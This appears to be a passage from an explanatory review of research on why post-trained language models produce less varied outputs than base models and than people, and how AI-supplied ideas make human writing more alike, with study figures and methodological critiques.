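A model could lose variety even if its judges did not prefer familiar writing. Suppose two story openings earn rewards of 0.80 and 0.79. A model that always uses the first averages 0.80, and one that alternates averages 0.795. Training for the highest average reward therefore teaches the model to drop the second opening, even though few readers could tell which was better. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this goal itself creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty for moving away from the starting model only opposes that pressure.

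*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, even the best solution to the penalised goal concentrates on few answers. The formula above shows why. With no typicality bias and $\beta$ at 0.002, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the better opening's relative probability by $e^5$, or about 148.

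Exactly equal rewards do not make a rare opening more common either. If the base model writes one opening 900 times as often as another, and both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at 900 because nothing in the training goal favors the rarer one.

Averaging different tastes can also favour bland text. If a third of judges like a deadpan opening best, a third a lyrical one and a third a comic one, and all of them rank a plain opening second, the plain opening beats each of the others in two comparisons out of three. A single reward fitted to those comparisons ranks the plain opening first, although no judge prefers plain or familiar writing as such. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites a proof that pooling judges with different criteria amounts to a Borda count, an election rule that rewards options for ranking fairly high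 with everybody.

Nathan Lambert, who helps train the open Olmo models, makes a similar argument from experience in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*. He writes that developers optimise for an average user, which suppresses quirks. He also describes pressures that have little to do with judges' tastes. Developers balance style against helpfulness, clarity and honesty, and style is harder to measure. They also train models to avoid strong opinions, and people paid per item to produce training data have a reason to move on from rich answers that take longer to read. Lambert does not measure how much each pressure contributes.

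### Learning from narrow examples

Before preference training, developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much output diversity is lost at each stage in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* They used the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, whose developers have released copies of the model from every stage.

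Three lines of models start from the same Olmo 3 base. The Think line was first trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from two other models. The Instruct line started from the resulting model and was trained further on examples from a broader set of sources. Both lines then went through preference training and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, and training makes those that score well more likely, for instance correct answers to arithmetic problems. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

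Karouzos and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to summaries and stories, and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows the average changes in diversity in percentage points, with the base model's diversity set to 100.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
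| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93 |

The Think line lost most of its diversity before preference training, which then removed little, perhaps because less diversity remained. Preference training removed much more from the Instruct line, so typicality bias could have played a larger part there. Reinforcement learning on its own reduced diversity only a little on average, which suggests that maximising reward does not always produce the collapse that theory allows. The loss was larger on some tasks, such as school mathematics problems, where this stage removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity from the Instruct line.

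Karouzos and colleagues attribute the early loss in the Think line to learning from only two models. The Instruct line's broader examples restored a median of 40 percent of what had been lost. But that line started from an already narrowed model, so the comparison does not show that the number of sources was the cause.

Skobelev and colleagues show that training a model to imitate examples can make its writing more varied. They fine-tuned four small assistant models on people's real answers to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, pairs of answers from three of the models were 1.6 to 2.9 times as alike as pairs of human answers. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models began with more varied solutions than people write, and fine-tuning reduced that variety towards the human level. Supervised fine-tuning seems to pull a model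 towards the variety of its examples, so it may learn a narrow range from examples written by two models.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) provide further evidence that collapse does not require preference training, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told models to choose among a few options at stated rates, such as heads half the time, and repeated each request 200 times. They measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated rates. The error was 0.20 in the base version of Mistral 7B and 0.45 in the assistant version, which its developers describe as having had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training from human feedback. In OLMo 2, the error rose at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

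Additional training alone does not cause the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder, a Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens of text and code without instruction tuning, had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20. The assistant made from the same base model had an error of 0.54.

Another possible cause is the chat template, the fixed set of markers that software places around a user's message and the model's reply. Zhang and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yun and colleagues that attributes a loss of diversity to rigid templates. Since the same markers precede every reply in post-training, a model might learn to associate them with one style of answer. But Jang and colleagues' results show that templates cannot be the whole cause. The researchers kept the prompt fixed and varied how much of the post-training change they added to a model's parameters. In Qwen2.5, the error was 0.20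 with none of the change, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 1.25 times the change.

### Where the lighthouses come from

The lighthouse stories do not fit the typicality account neatly. If post-training only strengthened what was already common, their heroes should have common names, but the name Elias is about 900 times as frequent in the generated stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, and it is rare in web text too. These counts do not rule out that a base model already favours the name when asked for a story.

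Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source in OLMo 3's public training data. The post-training data contained 78,958 stories, of which only 3,053, about 4 percent, used any of the 11 words. The share rose from 3 percent in the supervised fine-tuning data to 8 percent in the preference data and 11 percent in the reinforcement learning data. Even 11 percent is far below 88 percent, so using the words only as often as the data does cannot produce the observed repetition.

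Many of the other stories involved copyrighted characters or adult content. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training models to avoid both leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. Nobody has tested this by retraining the model without the 3,053 stories.

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) say the search traced the pattern to its source documents, but the counts don't establish that. Their own experiments with 20 models also suggest that removing those documents might not stop the repetition, because when they banned the overused names, the models began to overuse new ones. Jang and colleagues found the same effect with numbers. GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of requests for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and when they forbade 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent. A model's tendency to repeat an answer may have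 a more general cause, even if a particular story in the training data determines which answer it repeats.

### Base models and assistants compared

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four assistants built from it. Asked for random whole numbers from 0 to 10, the assistants heavily overused 7. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, as the sharpening formula would predict. The assistants were also more predictable in games. In a hiding game against an opponent that always searched the spot the model was most likely to choose, the 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5 percent of rounds, and the best assistant of that size won 53 percent.

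West and Potts also held contests for four-line poems on four everyday topics, with separate contests for originality, pleasantness and overall preference. Each contest had five poems from the base model and five from each of two assistants, and paid judges compared the poems in pairs. The base model won every contest for originality and none for pleasantness. Its winning poem about coffee begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one of the assistants' begins "Rich aroma fills the air".

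The base model ranked first for preference in one of the four contests, and its median rank was 10.5 out of 15. Across all the poems, the rank correlation between originality and preference was only −0.08, so the judges did not systematically rank original poems lower. Preference correlated more strongly with pleasantness, at 0.34. The test covered only four topics, but it distinguishes originality as judges perceive it from a count of unseen word sequences, the measure on which the post-trained OLMo-7B had beaten its base model at poetry.

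Karouzos and colleagues found a sharper contrast in fiction. Stories that the Think and Instruct lines wrote from the same prompt were 63 percent less diverse than the base model's. But GPT-4.1 mini, as judge, preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97 percent of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety and won only about half of the comparisons. Readers who agreed with the judge would usually prefer a Think or Instruct story to one from the base model, but would get more similar stories if they repeated the request.

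The wording of the stories became more varied even as their content became more similar. In the Think line, a score for the variety of word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance between the stories' embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that preference training makes wording more conventional, because they compared each text with the web. Two stories can be worded differently and still consist of phrases that are common online.

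Some of the base models' variety is also worthless because it consists of mistakes. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore credits variety only among outputs of adequate quality. The researchers had models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks. A program counted if it ran without errors and produced output, and two programs counted as different if their outputs differed on the same test data.

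Suppose a base model writes 8 working programs out of 32, all different, while an assistant writes 28 working programs of 14 kinds. The assistant repeats itself more but still provides more distinct working programs. Shypula and colleagues likewise found that preference-trained models produced more distinct working programs per batch than base models. Among working programs alone, however, they produced more duplicates than models with only supervised fine-tuning.

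For fiction, GPT-4.1 mini rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs. A pair's score was the product of the two quality ratings and one minus their similarity. Two base-model stories with quality 0.4 and similarity 0.1 would score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.14. Two stories from a preference-trained model with quality 0.9 and similarity 0.5 would score 0.41. Preference-trained models scored higher than base models, although their stories were more alike when quality was ignored. The result depends heavily on how much weight the formula gives to quality and on quality ratings from a single model.

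The relevant comparison depends on who the output is for. A writer who wants ten usable ideas from one batch benefits from a model that rarely fails. A newspaper's readers see only what writers have kept, so what matters for them is how varied the good outputs are.

For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When they looked only at correct answers, 83 percent of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, and 38 percent remained on one set of programming problems. The narrowing also varies by type of request. Skobelev and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which preference training made summaries less diverse but had no meaningful effect on the diversity of answers to general instructions.

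*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) seems to contradict these comparisons. Mahapatra counted 24 features of style, such as headings, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", and divided each count by the feature's frequency in human text. The average ratio did not differ significantly between the base model and the assistant in any of four matched pairs. Mahapatra concludes that alignment training does not make the distinctive style of machine text worse.

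The numbers do not support such a firm conclusion. From base model to assistant, the average ratio rose in three pairs, by 1,194, 174 and 138 percent, and fell by 14 percent in the fourth. With only 24 features, a few of them extreme, even a large change can fail to reach statistical significance. The study measured how far a model's habits depart from human ones, which is different from how much its outputs vary. It does show that some base models have strong habits of their own. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human text did, though that text was not Llama's training data.

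### What narrowed models still know

Jang and colleagues also found that an assistant may be able to describe a range of answers that it almost never produces. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70 percent and B 30 percent of the time. It answered A in all 200 separate requests, but when asked to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70 and 30 percent. Across five such tasks, they tried eight ways of requesting one answer at a time, including step-by-step reasoning, and the average error was at least 0.43 with each. The error fell to 0.03 when the model listed sample answers or stated the probabilities.

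The prompts in those tasks already stated the right percentages, so the model could mostly repeat them. Opinion surveys are a harder test because the model has to supply the distribution itself. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, each with five possible answers, and had GPT-4o answer as 100 different imaginary respondents. The pooled answers differed from the real ones by 0.46. Asking GPT-4o in a single request for the percentage of the public that would choose each answer reduced the difference to 0.22.

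Researchers asked GPT-4o to answer survey questions as an imaginary respondent, repeating each question 50 times. In 57 percent of cases, all 50 answers were identical. After post-training, the model evidently retained more information about how opinions vary than its separate answers showed. Zhang and colleagues' prompting method relies on the same gap. But a survey question supplies the possible answers. A pupil who wants something new to write about the clock needs a model that can generate the options as well as estimate how common they are.

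## How alike model outputs are

A pupil who gets a dull idea for a letter about the hall clock could ask another company's model for a better one, but this helps only if the two models tend to give different answers. The lighthouse keepers in stories from four developers' models suggest that the answers may be similar. Researchers have compared dozens of models on a much wider range of requests, but they disagree about how much similarity is too much.

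### The Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real chatbot requests that have no single right answer, a dataset they call Infinity-Chat. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these requests 50 times each, and analysed 25 of the models in detail.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from two different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 1,250 answers that the 25 models gave to a request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had its own way of answering.

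The study also tested the automatic judges that developers use in training. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, with 15 answers to each of 50 requests. They also compared pairs of answers and often disagreed about which was better. Jiang and colleagues then scored the same answers using the perplexity of 56 language models, the ratings of six reward models trained to predict human preferences, and the ratings of four models prompted to act as judges. The machine scores correlated less strongly with the average human rating for answers of similar quality and for answers that people disagreed about most.

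Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward model will therefore favour one of several answers that people like equally, and that a language model trained with it will overuse that answer. The calculation for preference training showed that even a small gap in reward can cause this overuse.

However, correlations fall automatically when the answers differ less in quality. Suppose a judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1, score and quality correlate at 0.89. If its standard deviation is only 0.3, the same judge's correlation is 0.51. Disagreement among raters also lowers correlations, because an average of 25 conflicting ratings measures quality less precisely than an average of 25 ratings that agree. The lower correlations thus don't show that judges make larger errors on these answers. The errors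 can still harm training, since an error of 0.5 is larger than most of the real differences between the answers.

### A harder baseline

A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know what ordinary answers would score. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those for pairs of answers to different requests, which typically have a similarity of about 0.1. One such pair consists of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, consider this baseline far too low. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a length, so they would score much higher even if two people with nothing in common had written them.

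Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured how similar answers to the same request are when they express different ideas, such as when one compares time to a river and another compares it to a thief. Jiang and colleagues provided the answers, which came from 43 models. For each of 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers and assigned every answer one main idea. For 50 requests, an algorithm grouped the answers by their embeddings. The median similarity between answers with different ideas was 0.70 with Claude's labels and 0.72 with the algorithm's groups.

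| Pairs of answers to the same request | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different ideas, by embedding groups | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs | 81% | 61% |

The figures for all pairs come from Jiang and colleagues' test of min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. The shares were at least as high with ordinary sampling.

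Two answers can therefore score above 0.8 without making the same point. But pairs chosen without regard to their ideas score above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so many of the pairs chosen this way must share an idea. If every pair that shares an idea scores above 0.8, and 20 percent of the other pairs do too, about 52 percent of all pairs must share an idea for the total above 0.8 to reach 61 percent. If 32 percent of the other pairs score above 0.8, the figure is about 43 percent. These figures are minimums, because more pairs must share an idea if some of those that do score below 0.8. They are also approximate, because the percentages come from different sets of requests and different sampling settings, but they still suggest a good deal of repetition.

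The embedding groups probably make the baseline too high, because two answers that express the same idea can fall into different groups if their wording differs. Claude's labels don't depend on embeddings, but they are one language model's classification of other language models' output. Both baselines also consist entirely of model output. Models may share phrasing that appears only when they write on the same topic, which would make their different ideas look more alike than different ideas from people.

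### Rivers, weavers and thieves

The main example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request "Write a metaphor involving time". Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers of 25 models in two dimensions and described two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had Claude label what each answer compared time to. They labelled 2,150 of the answers from *Artificial Hivemind* the same way.

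| Comparison | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares for the new answers add up to more than 100 percent because some answers contained several comparisons. Sculptors were the second most common comparison, at 18.4 percent.

Of the 617 new answers that used a single comparison, 85.1 percent used the river. The rest form a long tail of other metaphors, and weavers are too rare to be a second main cluster. By the Hill-Shannon formula, these answers are as diverse as 1.86 equally common comparisons, which makes them more concentrated than two equal clusters would be.

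Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. They stress the tail of less common answers because it means models sometimes produce alternatives without being asked, so better prompts might bring out more. But much of the tail came from five models that often replied with a list of metaphors. Of the 37 metaphors in the new answers, 26 appeared only in answers that listed more than one.

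The topic of time also favoured the original argument. Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics in advance, including love, travel and the Internet, and individual models gave their least varied answers about time.

Nobody knows how many people would choose the river as a metaphor for time. The metaphor goes back to Heraclitus, and English speakers routinely talk about time as something that moves. If researchers asked people to complete "as busy as a", most would probably give the same answer. Jiang and colleagues collected people's ratings but not their answers, so they can't tell whether models' answers vary less than people's or about as much. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers but left them out because they suspected that most were machine-written.

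The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers also lacks a baseline. Fifty answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 models, so eight is closer to complete separation between models than to complete mixing. No one has estimated how many of 25 truly varied writers would appear among their 50 most similar answers.

Jiang and colleagues posted a revised version in October 2026, the month after the critique. In it, they describe the clusters as "two visually prominent regions" of the plot, although they still mention two primary visual clusters elsewhere. They also concede that answers to different requests are "not a matched baseline". They originally called for changes in training, and now count sampling methods as part of the solution. The revision still has no human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.805 within their own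 15 models, so the similarity scores are not in dispute.

### Models compared with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on simpler tasks. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, they gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. *PNAS Nexus* published the study in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

In the Alternate Uses Task, participants list creative uses for an object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they start from a given word and keep writing down the next word that comes to mind. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* gives an example that runs from fire through candle, wax and honey to zebra. In the Divergent Association Task, participants name ten words that are as unrelated to each other as possible.

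For the main comparison, Wenger and Kenett kept one model from each of seven developers. They embedded each participant's answers and measured the distance (1 minus the similarity) between every pair of participants. Larger distances mean more varied answers.

| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
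| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people. They scored slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. The people and the models had the same prompts, so a shared topic cannot explain why the models' answers were so much more alike.

Phrasing explains part of the gap. The models at first described their uses for an object at greater length than people did, so Wenger and Kenett changed the instructions until the lengths roughly matched. They then compared only one-word uses and found an average distance of 0.708 between models and 0.850 between people, a gap about half the size of the one in the table.

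Switching to another company's model made almost no difference to how alike the outputs were. In a separate comparison, outputs from five Llama models, all made by Meta, were 0.441 apart on average, compared with 0.445 for models from different developers.

Wenger and Kenett also tried to make the models' answers more varied. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance between answers on the Alternate Uses Task from 0.459 to 0.576. But telling them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it, to 0.492, so a greater distance does not always mean more creativity.

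Some participants may have used chatbots, which would make people look less varied than they are. Wenger and Kenett therefore checked their results against human answers from before chatbots became common and found broadly similar variety. More serious limits are that the models are now old and that listing uses for a fork is very different from writing an essay. The participants also had different life experiences, whereas every model in the main comparison was given the same instruction to be a helpful assistant. Users who tell a model about themselves may get more varied answers.

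### Similar content in different forms

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, tested how well embedding similarity matches people's impressions. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity overall, in meaning and in form. Embedding similarity correlated with the ratings for meaning at 0.417, but not significantly with those for form. When Qiu and colleagues used the same embedding model to match the answers sentence by sentence, the correlation with meaning rose to 0.606. One pair had a similarity of 0.852, but people rated it 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

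Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 25 measures, using 279 requests from Infinity-Chat and 30 answers per model to each. For every measure, they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model, between answers from different models, and between random answers from the whole collection. They combined the three distances in one score:

$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

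A score of 1 means that answers from different models are as similar as answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are only as similar as random pairs.

| Measure | Within a model | Between models | Random pairs | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence matching | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
| Shared word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
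| Type of opening | 0.068 | 0.324 | 0.357 | 0.115 |

Different models' answers to the same request have similar content but share few word sequences. Each model also tends to open and close its answers in its own way. For example, a pupil might get a bulleted list from one model and a single warm paragraph from another, both recommending that schools help students connect.

The score of 0.905 overstates the agreement in content. Most random pairs answer different requests, so Qiu and colleagues' formula uses the same easy baseline that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. Answers from different models were 74 percent further apart in embedding distance than answers from the same model. If the distance between random pairs were 0.3, roughly what Schaeffer and colleagues found between different ideas, the score would be 0.62. Schaeffer and colleagues used a different embedding model, so 0.62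 is only an illustration.

### Three years of models

Whether models are becoming more alike also depends on the measure. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues at Duke University (2026) queried 69 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, 68 of which gave usable answers. The models did the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and answered the 100 Infinity-Chat requests. The researchers grouped the models into nine periods by release date and measured the distance between different companies' models within each period.

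On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Infinity-Chat, it fell less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, varying which model represented each company, and the distance fell every time.

The large drop appears only in the narrower task, and its cause is uncertain. Patel and colleagues collected one answer per request from each model and embedded each list of uses as a whole, without controlling for length. In Wenger and Kenett's study, lists with longer phrases looked slightly more alike, so part of the drop could come from newer models writing longer answers. Patel and colleagues take their results to suggest that models are becoming less creative, but the distance between models doesn't measure how original any one of them is, and their study has no human group.

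*Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds signs that different developers' later releases are becoming more alike, but it does not establish the cause.

Qiu and colleagues compared five families of open models, with one release per family in each year from 2024 to 2026, and found opposite trends on two measures of content. The distance between families fell by 10 percent when measured by embeddings of whole answers, but rose by 9.6 percent when measured by sentence matching, which agreed better with people's judgements of meaning. Newer models may increasingly cover the same general topics with different details. The families also became less alike in their vocabulary and in how they end an answer. Within a single model, however, answers to the same request became more alike on most measures. The size of the models varied from year to year,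 so none of these trends has a clear cause.

Wright and colleagues sent 200 differently worded requests about each of 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, to 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025, and counted the different claims in the responses. In every model family except Qwen, responses from newer versions tended to contain a wider range of claims.

This is compatible with the growing repetition within models that Qiu and colleagues found, because they repeated the same request while Wright and colleagues varied the wording. A newer model may vary its answers more when the request changes and still give nearly the same answer each time a request is repeated. Pupils who all type the same short question would therefore get similar answers, while someone who asked about a topic in many different ways would get more varied ones.

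Every model still made a narrower range of claims than a web search found. Up to 40 Google results per topic had an average diversity of 3,110, against 2,621 for GPT-5, the most diverse model. Giving models search results increased their diversity. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorise more, but the diversity measure counts false claims as well as true ones, so the smaller models' mistakes may have raised their scores.

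### Measuring originality in claims

None of these studies shows whether models make fewer novel claims than people do. To find out for letters about the hall clock, researchers would need letters from pupils who had answered the same request, at a similar length and without a model's help. Such letters are now hard to get, because answers collected online may come from chatbots, as Schaeffer and colleagues suspected of theirs, and older answers may be in the models' training data. Having pupils write under supervision would avoid both problems, though the sample would be smaller.

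The researchers could then use Wright and colleagues' method to extract and group the letters' claims. When Wright and colleagues checked the method, they found that the extraction model missed an average of 0.25 claims per three-sentence passage, and that about 14 percent of the ungrouped claims they tested belonged in an existing group. Each such missed match counts one claim as two, which raises the measured diversity. If the software misses more matches in rough prose than in polished prose, pupils' spelling and grammar will make them seem more original than they are.

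People would therefore have to check a sample of the matches from both groups of letters. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend testing any measure of similarity against human judgements. Their own results show that an embedding-based measure of variety can rise much more than the number of ideas. When they told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, one such measure rose from 43.7 to 120.2. The effective number of ideas, as labelled by Claude, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, and that change could be due to chance.

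Comparing equal numbers of letters can understate how much more varied pupils' claims are than a model's. A hundred letters might contain nearly every claim a repetitive model would ever make but only half of those a class of pupils would make. Wright and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much of each model's range its sample covers and trimming the larger samples until the coverage is equal. Researchers should also report how common the most frequent claim is, because an average can conceal a single dominant answer.

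Even fifty distinct claims could all be familiar to everyone at the school. To find new ones, the researchers would have to ask the newspaper's readers which claims they had seen before, or search its past issues. They would also have to check whether the new claims were true and relevant to the decision about the clock, since false or irrelevant claims can also be rare.

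## What happens when a model supplies the ideas

A model's repetitive suggestions affect a newspaper's readers only if writers use them. Writers can reject a suggestion, change it or use it as a starting point for something else.

### Better stories that resemble each other

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in the UK to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and the software prevented writers from copying and pasting it. Nearly nine in ten writers who could ask for an idea did.

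Another 600 people then rated six stories each on scales from 1 to 9, without knowing which writers had received help. The novelty score averaged their ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score covered whether the story suited its audience, could grow into a book and might find a publisher. Doshi and Hauser also measured how similar each story's embedding was to the average embedding of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100.

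| Change compared with writing alone | One idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Rated novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Rated usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The increases in similarity are small in absolute terms, but they equal 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the 8.1-point range of scores for stories that people wrote alone. The gains in ratings were also modest. With up to five ideas, novelty rose by about 0.3 points on the nine-point scale.

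Readers found the assisted stories both better and more novel, which doesn't fit the simplest form of the trade-off, in which a better text is less original. The loss of originality appeared only when the researchers compared the stories with one another. Readers couldn't compare them all because each saw just two stories on each topic. If a third of the sea stories had involved a hidden map, a reader would have seen it in both stories only about one time in nine, and might have found it fresh the rest of the time.

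The stories also stayed close to the ideas their writers had received. They were about 5 percent more similar to a GPT-4 idea than stories by people who wrote alone, which the researchers compared with a random idea on the same topic. Psychologists call this tendency to stay near a given starting point "anchoring."

GPT-4's ideas mainly helped participants who, before writing, had scored low on the Divergent Association Task, the test that asks for ten unrelated words. Access to five ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7 percent and the usefulness by 11.5 percent, which brought their stories level with those of the high scorers. The high scorers' own stories hardly changed.

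Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by taking the ideas while the group's stories become more alike. The size of the effect outside the experiment is hard to guess. Every request on a topic sent GPT-4 the same prompt, which probably made the ideas more alike than they would be if users had worded their own requests. The experiment also had no group that received ideas from other people, so it can't separate the effect of GPT-4's ideas from the effect of getting any idea.

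Sometimes the convergence is obvious. Axios' *Study* (2025) describes a brainstorming experiment by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, in which nine people using ChatGPT independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Participants who used their own thoughts and web searches produced a wider range of ideas.

### Supplying the idea or only the explanation

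*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) reports a newer experiment on whether it matters which part of a text the model provides. Participants wrote metaphors, each with a short explanation. One group worked without AI, another saw suggestions for both the metaphor and the explanation, and a third had to invent the metaphor and saw suggestions only for the explanation.

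Dong and Yakura then measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic. Suggested metaphors raised this similarity by 0.036. In the group that invented its own metaphors, it rose by 0.007, which could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers embedded each metaphor together with its explanation, that group's texts had also become more alike, by 0.046. The suggestions seem to have reduced the variety in whichever part of the text they supplied.

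Blind raters gave higher marks to people who had been given ideas, as with the short stories. Writers who care about ratings therefore have a reason to use this help, even though it makes the group's metaphors more alike.

The experiment also compared native and non-native speakers of English. Without AI, the non-native speakers produced more varied metaphors. When both groups had AI ideas, the researchers could no longer detect a difference, but their direct test of whether the gap had shrunk was not significant either. Non-native speakers who worked with the AI in their own language were a partial exception to the trade-off. AI ideas raised their ratings, and their metaphors still tended to be more varied. But they had chosen to use that language, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

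People added variety even when they used a model's ideas. Dong and Yakura had three models write metaphors in the role of imaginary people with the same backgrounds as the participants. Every collection the models produced was less varied than the metaphors of the people who had received AI ideas. Raising the temperature increased variety up to a limit, but the one setting that exceeded that limit, with GPT-4o mini, produced gibberish for one word in seven.

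### Counting the points in an essay

Argumentative essays make claims that can be counted, unlike stories and metaphors. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with the base model GPT-3, and a third with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on human feedback. When a writer pressed the tab key, the software offered five ways to continue. Writers accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions they requested, and roughly a third of each assisted essay came from the model.

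To compare content, the researchers had another model, GPT-3.5, summarise each essay in about seven key points. The software had recorded every keystroke, so they could also estimate where each point came from. They matched each point to the closest sentence in the essay and credited the point to the writing model if that model had produced more than half of the sentence's characters. By this count, models supplied about 40 percent of the points in a typical assisted essay.

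An essay's homogenization score is its average similarity to the other essays on its topic. If $D_t$ is the set of essays on topic $t$, the score of essay $d$ is

$$\text{hom}(d \mid t) = \frac{1}{|D_t| - 1} \sum_{d' \in D_t,\, d' \neq d} \text{sim}(d, d')$$

The researchers also grouped similar key points and divided the number of groups by the number of points to get the share of points that are distinct. The result depends on how similar two points must be to count as the same.

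| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct points, stricter matching | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Distinct points, looser matching | 54% | 51% | 49% |

Of GPT-3 and InstructGPT, only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. Writers used both models about equally, so the difference probably comes from what they suggested. The five suggestions InstructGPT gave at a time were nearly twice as similar to each other as GPT-3's. This is consistent with the idea that training on feedback makes a model's output less varied, and here the effect carried over into what people wrote.

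The main similarity measure is crude. It looks for the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. "The school should repair the clock" and "The school should not repair the clock" score 0.92 out of 1, while "Leave the clock broken" and "Don't fix the clock" score 0.5. Padmakumar and He found the same trend with an embedding-based measure, so the result is less likely to be an accident of wording.

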